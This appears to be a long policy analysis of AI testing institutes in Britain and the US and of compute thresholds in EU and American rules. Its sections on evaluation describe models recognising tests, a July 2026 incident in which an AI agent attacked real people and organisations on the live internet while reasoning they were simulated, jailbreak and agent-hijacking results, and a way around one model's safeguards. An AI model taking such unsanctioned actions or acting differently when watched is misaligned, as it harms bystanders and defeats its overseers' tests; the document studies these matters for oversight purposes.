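On February 14, 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the interior ministry. Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change".

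So ministers had officially dropped bias, one of the harms they had named in 2023, and given several others more prominence, while promising that the testers' work would not change. That promise could be true if bias had never taken up much of the testers' time. The institute had also tested for weapons and cyberattack risks from the beginning, so most of its stated purpose survived, and the new name is weak evidence of a new purpose.

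The discarded harms continued, however. In September 2026, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, set out evidence of harm from sexual deepfakes, facial recognition and software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities. The committee credited the government with important steps against some risks, especially those to national security. But it found that no single body coordinates the regulation of AI, which leaves some people without redress.

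### What an evaluation can and cannot establish

Testers learn much less about a model's abilities when it fails to break into a computer network than when it succeeds, because the failure may be due to poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. They therefore try to make success easy. The AI Security Institute has tested models' hacking skills with some safety filters disabled and, until the summer of 2026, with access to the open internet.

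Rare behavior is easy to miss. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs. The chance of never seeing it in 122 runs is 0.999 to the power of 122, or about 89%. If testers see nothing in 122 runs, they can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 2.4%. That might be reassuring for a tool with a dozen users, but not for a model that works on millions of tasks a day.

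It is harder still to learn how a model will behave outside the test. A model may recognize that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on December 2, 2026, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

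That figure does not show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. To find out, testers would want to compare suspicious runs with unsuspecting ones, but a rate of 96% leaves only four unsuspecting runs in every hundred. The model might also be just as suspicious in ordinary use, in which case its behaviour in tests could be a fair guide to its behaviour there.

Anthropic's own audit came nearer to the question. It used tools that read a model's internal states, and in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts it found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a real choice. The figures for three of the company's other recent models were between 32% and 36%. Writing on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about how, or how much, this awareness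 changes behavior. Without that information, readers can't tell how much less to trust the other safety results.

Evaluations cannot establish how much danger is acceptable. Testers can report that a model attacks bystanders in one run out of five, or one out of 10,000, but somebody else has to decide whether that rate should delay its release.

### The July 2026 incident

On July 28, 2026, the AI Security Institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, published a week later, staff had given several models the same cybersecurity challenge, for 122 runs in total. In 10 of those runs, an AI agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations on the live internet. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

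Nine of the 10 runs involved one model, Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It went beyond the task in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. If the two organizations counted the same runs, the other models did so in one of their 79 runs.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then rebuilt the challenge in simulation to find out why. They were particularly interested in a run in which the model had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they rely on. In the reconstructions, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it would say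 that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar behavior in models from other companies.

These results complicate the usual worry about evaluation awareness, that a model will behave well because it thinks someone is watching. Here the model behaved worse when it believed it was in a test, and it mistook real people for simulated ones. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behavior as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, since a model that makes this mistake once may make it again outside the laboratory.

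The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that by October 1 the institute had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reassessed how it designed them. It then resumed most of its testing.

### Seventeen days without early access

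The institute has no legal right to see a model. Developers had voluntarily let it test their models before release, but this arrangement proved fragile in September 2026. On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British testers until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said the aim was to ensure US systems were secure first, and that the policy applied "because they're American companies".

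Anthropic had already withheld a model called Mythos 5.1, offering it only to a set of American organizations. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model to the institute.

The White House then changed its mind. On October 11, seventeen days after the earlier report, the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access to their models. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) described the change as a softer stance on international safety work.

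The evidence from this dispute points mostly to the power of another government rather than that of the companies. The companies did not start the dispute, and Anthropic said it was working with American officials to widen access as quickly as possible. But the companies could comply with the request without breaking any British law. The Labour Party had promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models in its manifesto for the 2024 election, which it won. Rough found that by October 2026 the Labour government had not introduced such a law. Companies may have contributed to the delay, but the delay alone doesn't show that they did.

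The interruption also led some of the institute's admirers to suggest other work for it. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue that it can no longer count on early access to new models and has much to offer besides testing models before release. They propose that it help build a British industry of private AI testing firms, which by a government estimate could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They acknowledge that this would take the institute beyond its remit as a security research body.

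Béland and Howlett's theory would predict such a proposal, which offers jobs, contracts and a market to people who know how to test models. But one article by two people writing in a personal capacity is weak evidence for a whole constituency. The two writers also warn against giving the institute too much to do, whereas a determined promoter would presumably accept any task that kept it going.

### Ten gaps and a letter

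On November 18, 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten critical gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. The first is "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". The committee found that Britain still had no such thresholds three years after the institute opened and two and a half years after ministers in Seoul promised to work on them.

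The committee called the institute's work invaluable but pointed out that the institute is not a regulator. It wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. It concluded that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. On this view, even better tests would not make the testers the right people to fill the first gap.

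The other nine gaps are different because each describes an absent measure rather than a harm. They include missing powers to obtain models and halt their deployment, missing rules on reporting incidents, and weak protection for whistleblowers. The committee had good reasons to want these powers, particularly after September. But officials would find it hard to use a power to stop a model until somebody had filled the first gap by saying when a model should be stopped. The committee also thought Britain could become a leading exporter of AI testing services, so it, too, saw economic growth as a reason to support testing.

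Eleven days later the institute's directors warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI companies were using their models to build the next ones, and that this was speeding up development (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read parts of the letter aloud to a parliamentary committee on November 30, and Byrne (2026) published a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

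Some of the letter concerns the institute's own methods. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post summarizing the four-page letter, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognized that it was being tested in 85% of runs, although the testers had tried to disguise the tests. The post also describes the directors' concern that companies use their most capable models internally for months before any outside tester sees them. If they do, a test shortly before release comes too late to catch dangers that arise while a company is using the model to build its successor.

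The letter is more exact than the 2023 statements about how the danger would arise, but the directors describe the harm only as potentially significant, and the passages Burnham read out set no level at which anyone should act. Burnham responded with four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification and AI for good. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, centers on the first, that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Loss of control was now the main concern, though ministers had named it the most unlikely of the institute's concerns in 2023 and left it off their list of examples in 2025.

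Burnham's account of the timing slightly favors the garbage can model. Britain would lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham had said in September that AI would be at the top of its agenda. Conversations to prepare for that role, including some with the AI companies, had suggested that the government should change its position. The G20 role and its focus on AI were therefore already planned two months before the letter arrived. This is only slight support for the model because the government also had plenty of news to react to. Several AI agents had escaped their operators' control over the summer, and Burnham told the committee that Britain's cybersecurity center had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

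### Whether the tests found the problem

The best argument against a garbage can reading is that the institute found real flaws and companies fixed some of them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that its pre-release tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in its safeguards, some of which had led to engineering fixes. Anthropic said the same month that it had restructured its safeguards because of one discovery by government testers. Nobody could have listed these weaknesses in 2023, because most of the models did not exist. On this view, the institute should not have to define the problems before it starts testing, because testing is how it finds them.

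It's a strong argument, and it explains the early years better than the garbage can model does. However, many of the flaws that testing found and companies fixed were new ways around safeguards against known harms, such as help with biological weapons. The July incident is a better example of a problem that emerged from testing. The institute had set out to measure hacking skill, and learned that some models would attack bystanders and invent reasons why the bystanders were not real.

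The institute's next steps also support the learning explanation. Within about two months it had changed its tests, and by December its researchers were publishing work on why models are becoming harder to monitor. Henry de Zoete, now one of its two directors, had advised Sunak on AI in 2023, so at least one person brought the earlier experience with him.

The learning explanation fits British ministers less well, because they have had three years of test results and have not set the levels at which they would act. Burnham's statement shows that the results have reached them, and the results have changed which danger they talk about most. If the government answers the Commons committee by naming such levels, and uses the institute's tests to set them, the sequence will look much more like learning than it did in November 2026.

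## The US testing center under two administrations

The American counterpart of Britain's institute is an office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards. The department announced it as the US AI Safety Institute on November 1, 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened and two days after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. Donald Trump revoked that order when he returned to office in January 2025, but the institute stayed open. In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

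In late September 2026 Trump ordered the whole government to call AI "super intelligence", so the center's third name is no evidence of a new purpose. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes officials at NASA rushing to comply. NIST also put the new term at the top of its general web page on AI, which dates from 2017.

### Three mission statements

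The institute announced in 2023 was to develop standards for testing AI models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and to give researchers places to study emerging risks. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) says the Biden-era office worked to understand and define the risks of AI. So the government set up the office partly to find out what the problem was.

Lutnick took a different position in 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and he gave the center six tasks. The center's current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the same six almost word for word, but with "SI" in place of "AI".

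| | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Risks of AI in general, still to be defined | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | As in 2025 |
| Testing | Facilities for studying emerging risks | Voluntary tests of commercial models, comparisons of American and adversary systems | As in 2025 |
| Standards | Safety, security, testing, and authentication of AI-generated content | Security guidelines and voluntary industry standards | As in 2025 |
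| Work abroad | Cooperation with other countries' institutes | Opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation, keeping US dominance of standards | As in 2025 |

Testing, guidelines and voluntary agreements with developers continued under the new administration. It added the task of comparing American models with Chinese ones and nearly reversed the aim of the international work. None of the three statements specifies a level of danger at which anyone must act.

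Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a shift from public accountability and long-term risks toward speed and global competition. They can both be right, since MacKenzie was describing the center's work and Carvao was describing the reasons for it.

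There is good evidence that much of the work continued. In January 2025, just before Trump took office, the institute issued draft guidelines on preventing the misuse of powerful models. According to NIST, the center, now under its third name, is asking for comments until February 2027 on how to measure "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task. The center also kept testing American models before release. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it models with limited or no safeguards, on terms similar to those Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted in 2024. People had expected the center to turn from safety to accelerating AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

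The center's budget may also have stayed the same. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* puts it at $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, though a commercial blog is a weak source for federal spending.

### Measuring China's models

CAISI's public reports, unlike its private tests, have mostly covered Chinese models. Since its renaming in 2025, it has published assessments of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had directed it to evaluate such models and publish the results.

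NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The testers used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), including private ones they built with universities and other agencies. The best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

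CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. The American models complied with 8%. In a simulated environment, agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as the American agents to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their users' tasks. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

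The evaluation served three purposes. The jailbreak result concerns safety, the hijacking result matters to any government agency that might use the model, and the comparison of skill and price concerns competition. Lutnick summarized the findings by saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The test results would have been the same under a secretary who cared only about safety, which helps explain why testing carried over so easily from one administration to the next.

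CAISI's next DeepSeek report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), was much more plainly about competition. Its main finding was that the model, tested in April 2026, was about eight months behind the American frontier. The testers used nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and combined the results using item response theory, a method from exam design.

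The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converted ability to a scale on which every 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would have odds of about 13 to one, or a 93% chance.

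To turn points into months, CAISI looked for the American model that DeepSeek V4 Pro most resembled. That was GPT-5, about eight months old at the time. DeepSeek's own figures suggested a lag of only about two months. The choice of benchmarks explains much of the difference:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
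| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 46% | 79% |
| Translating software between languages (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

The gap is small on well-known public tests and large on tasks that developers were less likely to have trained for. Politicians chose the question, but the testers seem to have worked on it honestly. CAISI had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It also reported that DeepSeek's model was cheaper to run than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks, which did not help Lutnick's case. However, it estimated the 32% for hacking from only part of that benchmark.

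The eight-month figure is useful for judging how far ahead American companies are, but not for judging whether DeepSeek's model is dangerous. A hacking score of 32% might be alarming or harmless, depending on what an attacker could do with the model.

### A secret threshold

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that came closer to defining a problem. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities and a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could voluntarily give the government such a model up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

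The order gave this work to the Treasury and to security agencies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic spying and protects military networks, would decide which models crossed the threshold. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, would be only one of those consulted. Gizmodo, citing Wall Street Journal reporting, called the order a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did.

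Days later, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. On June 30, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser to let the center resume publishing. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd praised it for showing how leading Chinese models compared with American ones. CAISI released another report on July 17, finding that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 roughly matched an American model from the previous December. The timing alone doesn't establish whether Budd's letter helped.

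CAISI may have dropped content manipulation from its reports. In August, a Democratic congressman's letter to the Commerce Department (Khanna, 2026) cited reporting that the center's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer included findings on the subject. Foreign influence was still on the center's official list of tasks in November.

The White House said on August 3 that it had completed the voluntary testing framework. According to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), officials told a handful of companies the next day that the White House would not publish the framework, but planned a public event to promote it. Companies outside the briefing worried that they didn't know what they would be volunteering for.

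If the NSA has set its threshold, the American government may now have a stated harm tied to a test result, which Britain still lacks. But the order explicitly creates no licensing requirement, so a company would not have to do anything if its model crossed the threshold.

### Eighteen days without Fable

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department nevertheless ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to two models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected organizations. The company couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone.

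The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable's safeguards and make it find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order gave no specific details of the security concern. The company later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit.

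The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* took the concern more seriously. Anthropic had judged the version without safeguards too dangerous for public release, so an easy way around the safeguards would matter a great deal. Anthropic replied that the Amazon technique had not unlocked the more dangerous abilities.

According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department based the order on a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. The letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It is also unclear whether answering a foreigner's question counts as an export, since the user never receives the model. The department could argue that users can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenged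 the order.

This looks a lot like a solution from the garbage can. Officials had a tool for keeping technology from foreign armies and used it to address a flaw in a commercial product's safeguards. But officials with a clear goal might have done the same, because they had few other ways to stop a model quickly.

The alarm did not come from the testing center. Anthropic says that the government helped test Fable's safeguards before release, and that CAISI later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also has the most to gain from this account. If it is accurate, the department took the model off the market and its own experts then assessed it favorably.

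Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company also promised the government earlier access to important models, along with staff and computing power for testing. The episode is hard to explain as a simple case of company power, since officials withdrew a leading company's newest product over its objections.

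### New goals or accidents of timing

The main alternative to a garbage can reading is that a new administration had new goals and sensibly reused a competent office. This explanation fits 2025 well because the goal came before the work and the work matched it. Lutnick put the goal of a comparison with China in writing in June, the AI Action Plan repeated it in July, and CAISI delivered its DeepSeek report in September.

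A supporter of the garbage can model could answer that a new problem appeared just when the office needed one. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the same month that Trump repealed the order behind the institute. Memos and emails from the following months would help to decide between these accounts. If the White House asked for tests of Chinese models and then looked for someone to do them, the new goals explain the outcome. If staff proposed the tests to save their jobs, the center had an instrument constituency. If officials kept the office because nobody got around to closing it, and found it a purpose when they had to make a decision, the garbage can model would fit best. The public record consists mostly of finished announcements, which always present the goal as coming first.

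The events of 2026 are harder to explain by settled goals. The administration had told CAISI to publish evaluations, then reportedly told it to stop, and within weeks it was publishing again. The center's leadership also changed repeatedly. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, as director, then replaced him, reportedly after four days, with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. Fall resigned in July, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director.

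This fits the model's concept of fluid participation, but rivalry between agencies would also explain much of it. Cairncross's office gained a role in testing in June, and in September it asked companies to withhold new models from British testers. On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" and put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge, another sign that intelligence officials were gaining influence over AI policy. Commerce has little legal basis for defending the center, because the center's testing depends on voluntary agreements and Congress has not passed any of the main bills to regulate frontier AI.

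Comparing drafts of the June order could help show whether rivalry or timing kept CAISI from the leading role. Gizmodo mentions an earlier draft with a 90-day review period instead of the final 30 days. If the drafts gave CAISI the leading role until Burns's removal in April, the center may have lost that role because it had no settled director to argue for it. If the security agencies were in charge from the first draft, the turnover at CAISI probably made little difference.

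## Computing-power thresholds in US and European rules

Trump's 2026 order left the NSA to decide how good at hacking a model must be before it counts as a covered frontier model. Earlier rules used a much cruder measure, the amount of computation that went into training the model.

Developers count this computation, or training compute, in operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. For most large language models, the total is roughly 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens. Parameters are the numbers in the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter.

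The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 operations. This is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and below the American threshold of 10^26.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, a thousand of these chips would take about a year to reach 10^25 operations, and ten thousand would take about a year to reach 10^26.

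Lawmakers had practical reasons to base thresholds on computing power. A company has to plan its computing before training begins, so it can work out whether a rule will apply before there is a model to test. European lawmakers had this advantage in mind, according to *Recital 112* of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A cloud company can also check how much computing a customer used without seeing the model. Because computing is expensive, a high threshold affects few companies. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips would cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26.

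Most of these advantages would apply whatever danger a government was worried about. The link between compute and harm depends on two other claims, that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and that more capable models tend to be more dangerous.

### Four rules and two numbers

| Rule | Threshold | Danger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Tell the government about training plans, security and test results |
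| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | "Systemic risk" from the most advanced models | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | 10^26 | Catastrophic risk, which the law defines by casualties and damage | Publish reports on new models, report serious incidents and, for the largest companies, publish a safety framework |
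| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | 10^26 | Much the same as California's | Much the same, with 72 hours to report an incident |

Biden's order was the first rule in force to use a compute threshold, according to LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. The order's text, in the Federal Register (2023), describes the danger fairly exactly, as models that could find and exploit software flaws automatically, escape human oversight by deception, or make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The order gives no reason for its threshold of 10^26 operations, which was to apply only until the commerce secretary defined the technical conditions for reporting. The secretary was to update those conditions regularly.

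The order also told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who were training models that might help with cyberattacks. Until the department defined those models, the test would again be 10^26 operations on a sufficiently large computing cluster.

Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but Biden's Commerce Department had already put the number in the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export controls issued that month, as *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) notes. The new administration abandoned the framework in May. State Senator Scott Wiener had also used the number in SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

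A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which Wiener also wrote and which also set a threshold of 10^26. Its duties were much lighter, which suggests that the threshold had not been the main obstacle to signing the earlier bill. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must consider each year whether the law's definitions need updating, which could keep the threshold from becoming outdated.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same 10^26 threshold and an added requirement that the computing cost more than $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. Neither state derived the number from the harms it wanted to prevent.

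The stopgap threshold outlived the order that introduced it and served at least four purposes: reporting to the federal government, monitoring foreign customers, controlling exports and preventing catastrophes under state law. The garbage can model would lead us to expect this of a solution, but convenience could also explain it. A legislator who chose a different number would have had to defend it, and companies would have had to track two definitions. It's also reasonable to use one filter for several dangers if the most capable models cause all of them.

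A fixed threshold of 10^26 covers more models as developers train with more computing power. In July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model above the threshold, so it applied only to future models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that 81 models will have exceeded it by the end of 2028.

### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it planned to regulate AI according to its use. Software that screens job applicants would face strict rules, but a spam filter would not. A model like the one behind ChatGPT doesn't fit this plan well, because it can do both tasks and many others.

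In the usual account, ChatGPT exposed a gap in the draft EU AI Act. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, write that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised EU legislators in 2023. They describe the European Parliament's draft of June 2023 as the first to take full account of general-purpose AI.

Uuk (2026) gives a different account in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. Risto Uuk is head of European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. The institute and others warned in a public consultation in August 2021 that the proposal did not address general-purpose AI. That November, Slovenia, then chairing the Council of member states, suggested that such systems might need separate treatment. France took up the question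 in 2022, and by the end of that year the member states had agreed that providers of general-purpose systems should have some obligations. ChatGPT appeared on November 30, 2022, after most of this work was done. In Uuk's view, it made the problem politically impossible to ignore.

Uuk worked on these provisions for an organization that this account credits with seeing the gap first, so he is not a neutral source. But the steps Slovenia and France took are on the public record, and they make it hard to argue that nobody had noticed the problem before ChatGPT. The two accounts also conflict less than they seem to. Specialists can work on a question for a year and a half while most politicians pay no attention to it, and then a popular product opens what Kingdon would call a policy window.

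If Uuk is right, a problem came before the measure in this case, which counts against a garbage can reading of the chapter on general-purpose models. But the problem was not yet defined. Saying that a law doesn't address a kind of model describes a gap in the law, much as the complaint that nobody independently tests new models describes a gap in testing. Uuk adds that the risks of such models could not be understood from any single use, which is a good reason to regulate the models themselves but doesn't specify a harm.

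The European Parliament, the Council and the Commission agreed on the final structure, with stricter rules for models with systemic risk, on December 8, 2023, after a session that Gstrein and colleagues put at 36 hours. Biden had signed the American order less than six weeks earlier, so the negotiators already had an example of a compute threshold when they chose compute to pick out the most advanced models. Their working drafts might show whether they borrowed the idea or reached it independently.

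### What 10^25 stands for

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act (AI Act Service Desk) presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. *Recital 111* justifies this by calling training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and describes 10^25 as an initial threshold that should change with the technology. This reasoning supports using compute, but would support a threshold of 10^24 or 10^26 equally well.

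The danger is hard to define. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes possible harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. A model has high-impact capabilities if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This definition ranks models against each other and does not measure their danger. If every model were harmless, the best would still have high-impact capabilities, and a model that could help build a weapon might lose that status once enough newer models surpassed it.

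Tomić and Štimac (2025) make a related criticism of the whole Act in *Pinning Down an Octopus*. They argue that the Act defines AI mainly to set the scope of regulators' authority, without breaking the problem into specific issues that regulators could act on. They attribute this to the difficulty of the technology and the EU's need for consensus among governments with different interests, and expect later amendments to improve the definition.

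The Act lets regulators make exceptions to the computing-power threshold. A company whose model exceeds it must tell the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities and should be exempt from the extra duties. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to these duties if it is as capable as the most advanced models.

### Whether compute is a good proxy for risk

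The best-known criticism of these thresholds is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) by Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere. Hooker found that none of the policies using 10^25 or 10^26 had justified the number. Hooker also argued that better data and training methods were making small models rapidly more capable, so compute was becoming a poor guide to what a model could do. For example, Llama 3 8B easily outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B.

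That example is somewhat weaker than it looks, because parameter count is not the same as compute. Falcon had about 22 times as many parameters, but its developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta used about 15 trillion for the smaller Llama. By the formula above, Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24 operations and Llama 7.2 × 10^23, only about a fivefold difference. Still, Llama was the better model, and a threshold between the two would have covered only Falcon.

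Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk". More compute generally reduces a model's errors in predicting text, fewer errors generally mean more ability, and more ability generally means more risk, but there are exceptions at each step. They defend the threshold only as a first filter to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look. Tests of those models should then determine which safeguards a company needs. They also think most AI rules should not depend on compute, since a small model can discriminate against job applicants as easily as a large one.

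This defense is strongest when crossing the threshold has mild consequences. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that if a threshold only requires companies to register a model, a mistake only leads to some unnecessary paperwork. It calls compute and cost perhaps the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate the risks well themselves. This is a good answer to the worry about catching harmless models, but it is less help with dangerous models that fall below the threshold, because nobody will take the closer look that might have revealed the danger.

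Heim and Koessler set out five questions for regulators, beginning with which risks they want to counter and which models could pose them. The fourth is at what threshold of computing power models start to pose those risks. Governments seem to have answered the fourth question without a firm answer to the first. Heim and Koessler can explain the two existing thresholds only by comparing them with the largest models of the time. The American threshold was just above those models, and the European one was roughly level with them.

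### More efficient training and longer reasoning

Two developments have since weakened the connection between training compute and ability. The first is greater efficiency. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how developers can use distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, to get similar abilities with much less compute. The EU's rules don't require developers to count the larger model's training compute toward the smaller model's total. New York's legislators tried to close this gap in the bill they passed in June 2025 by also covering models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million.

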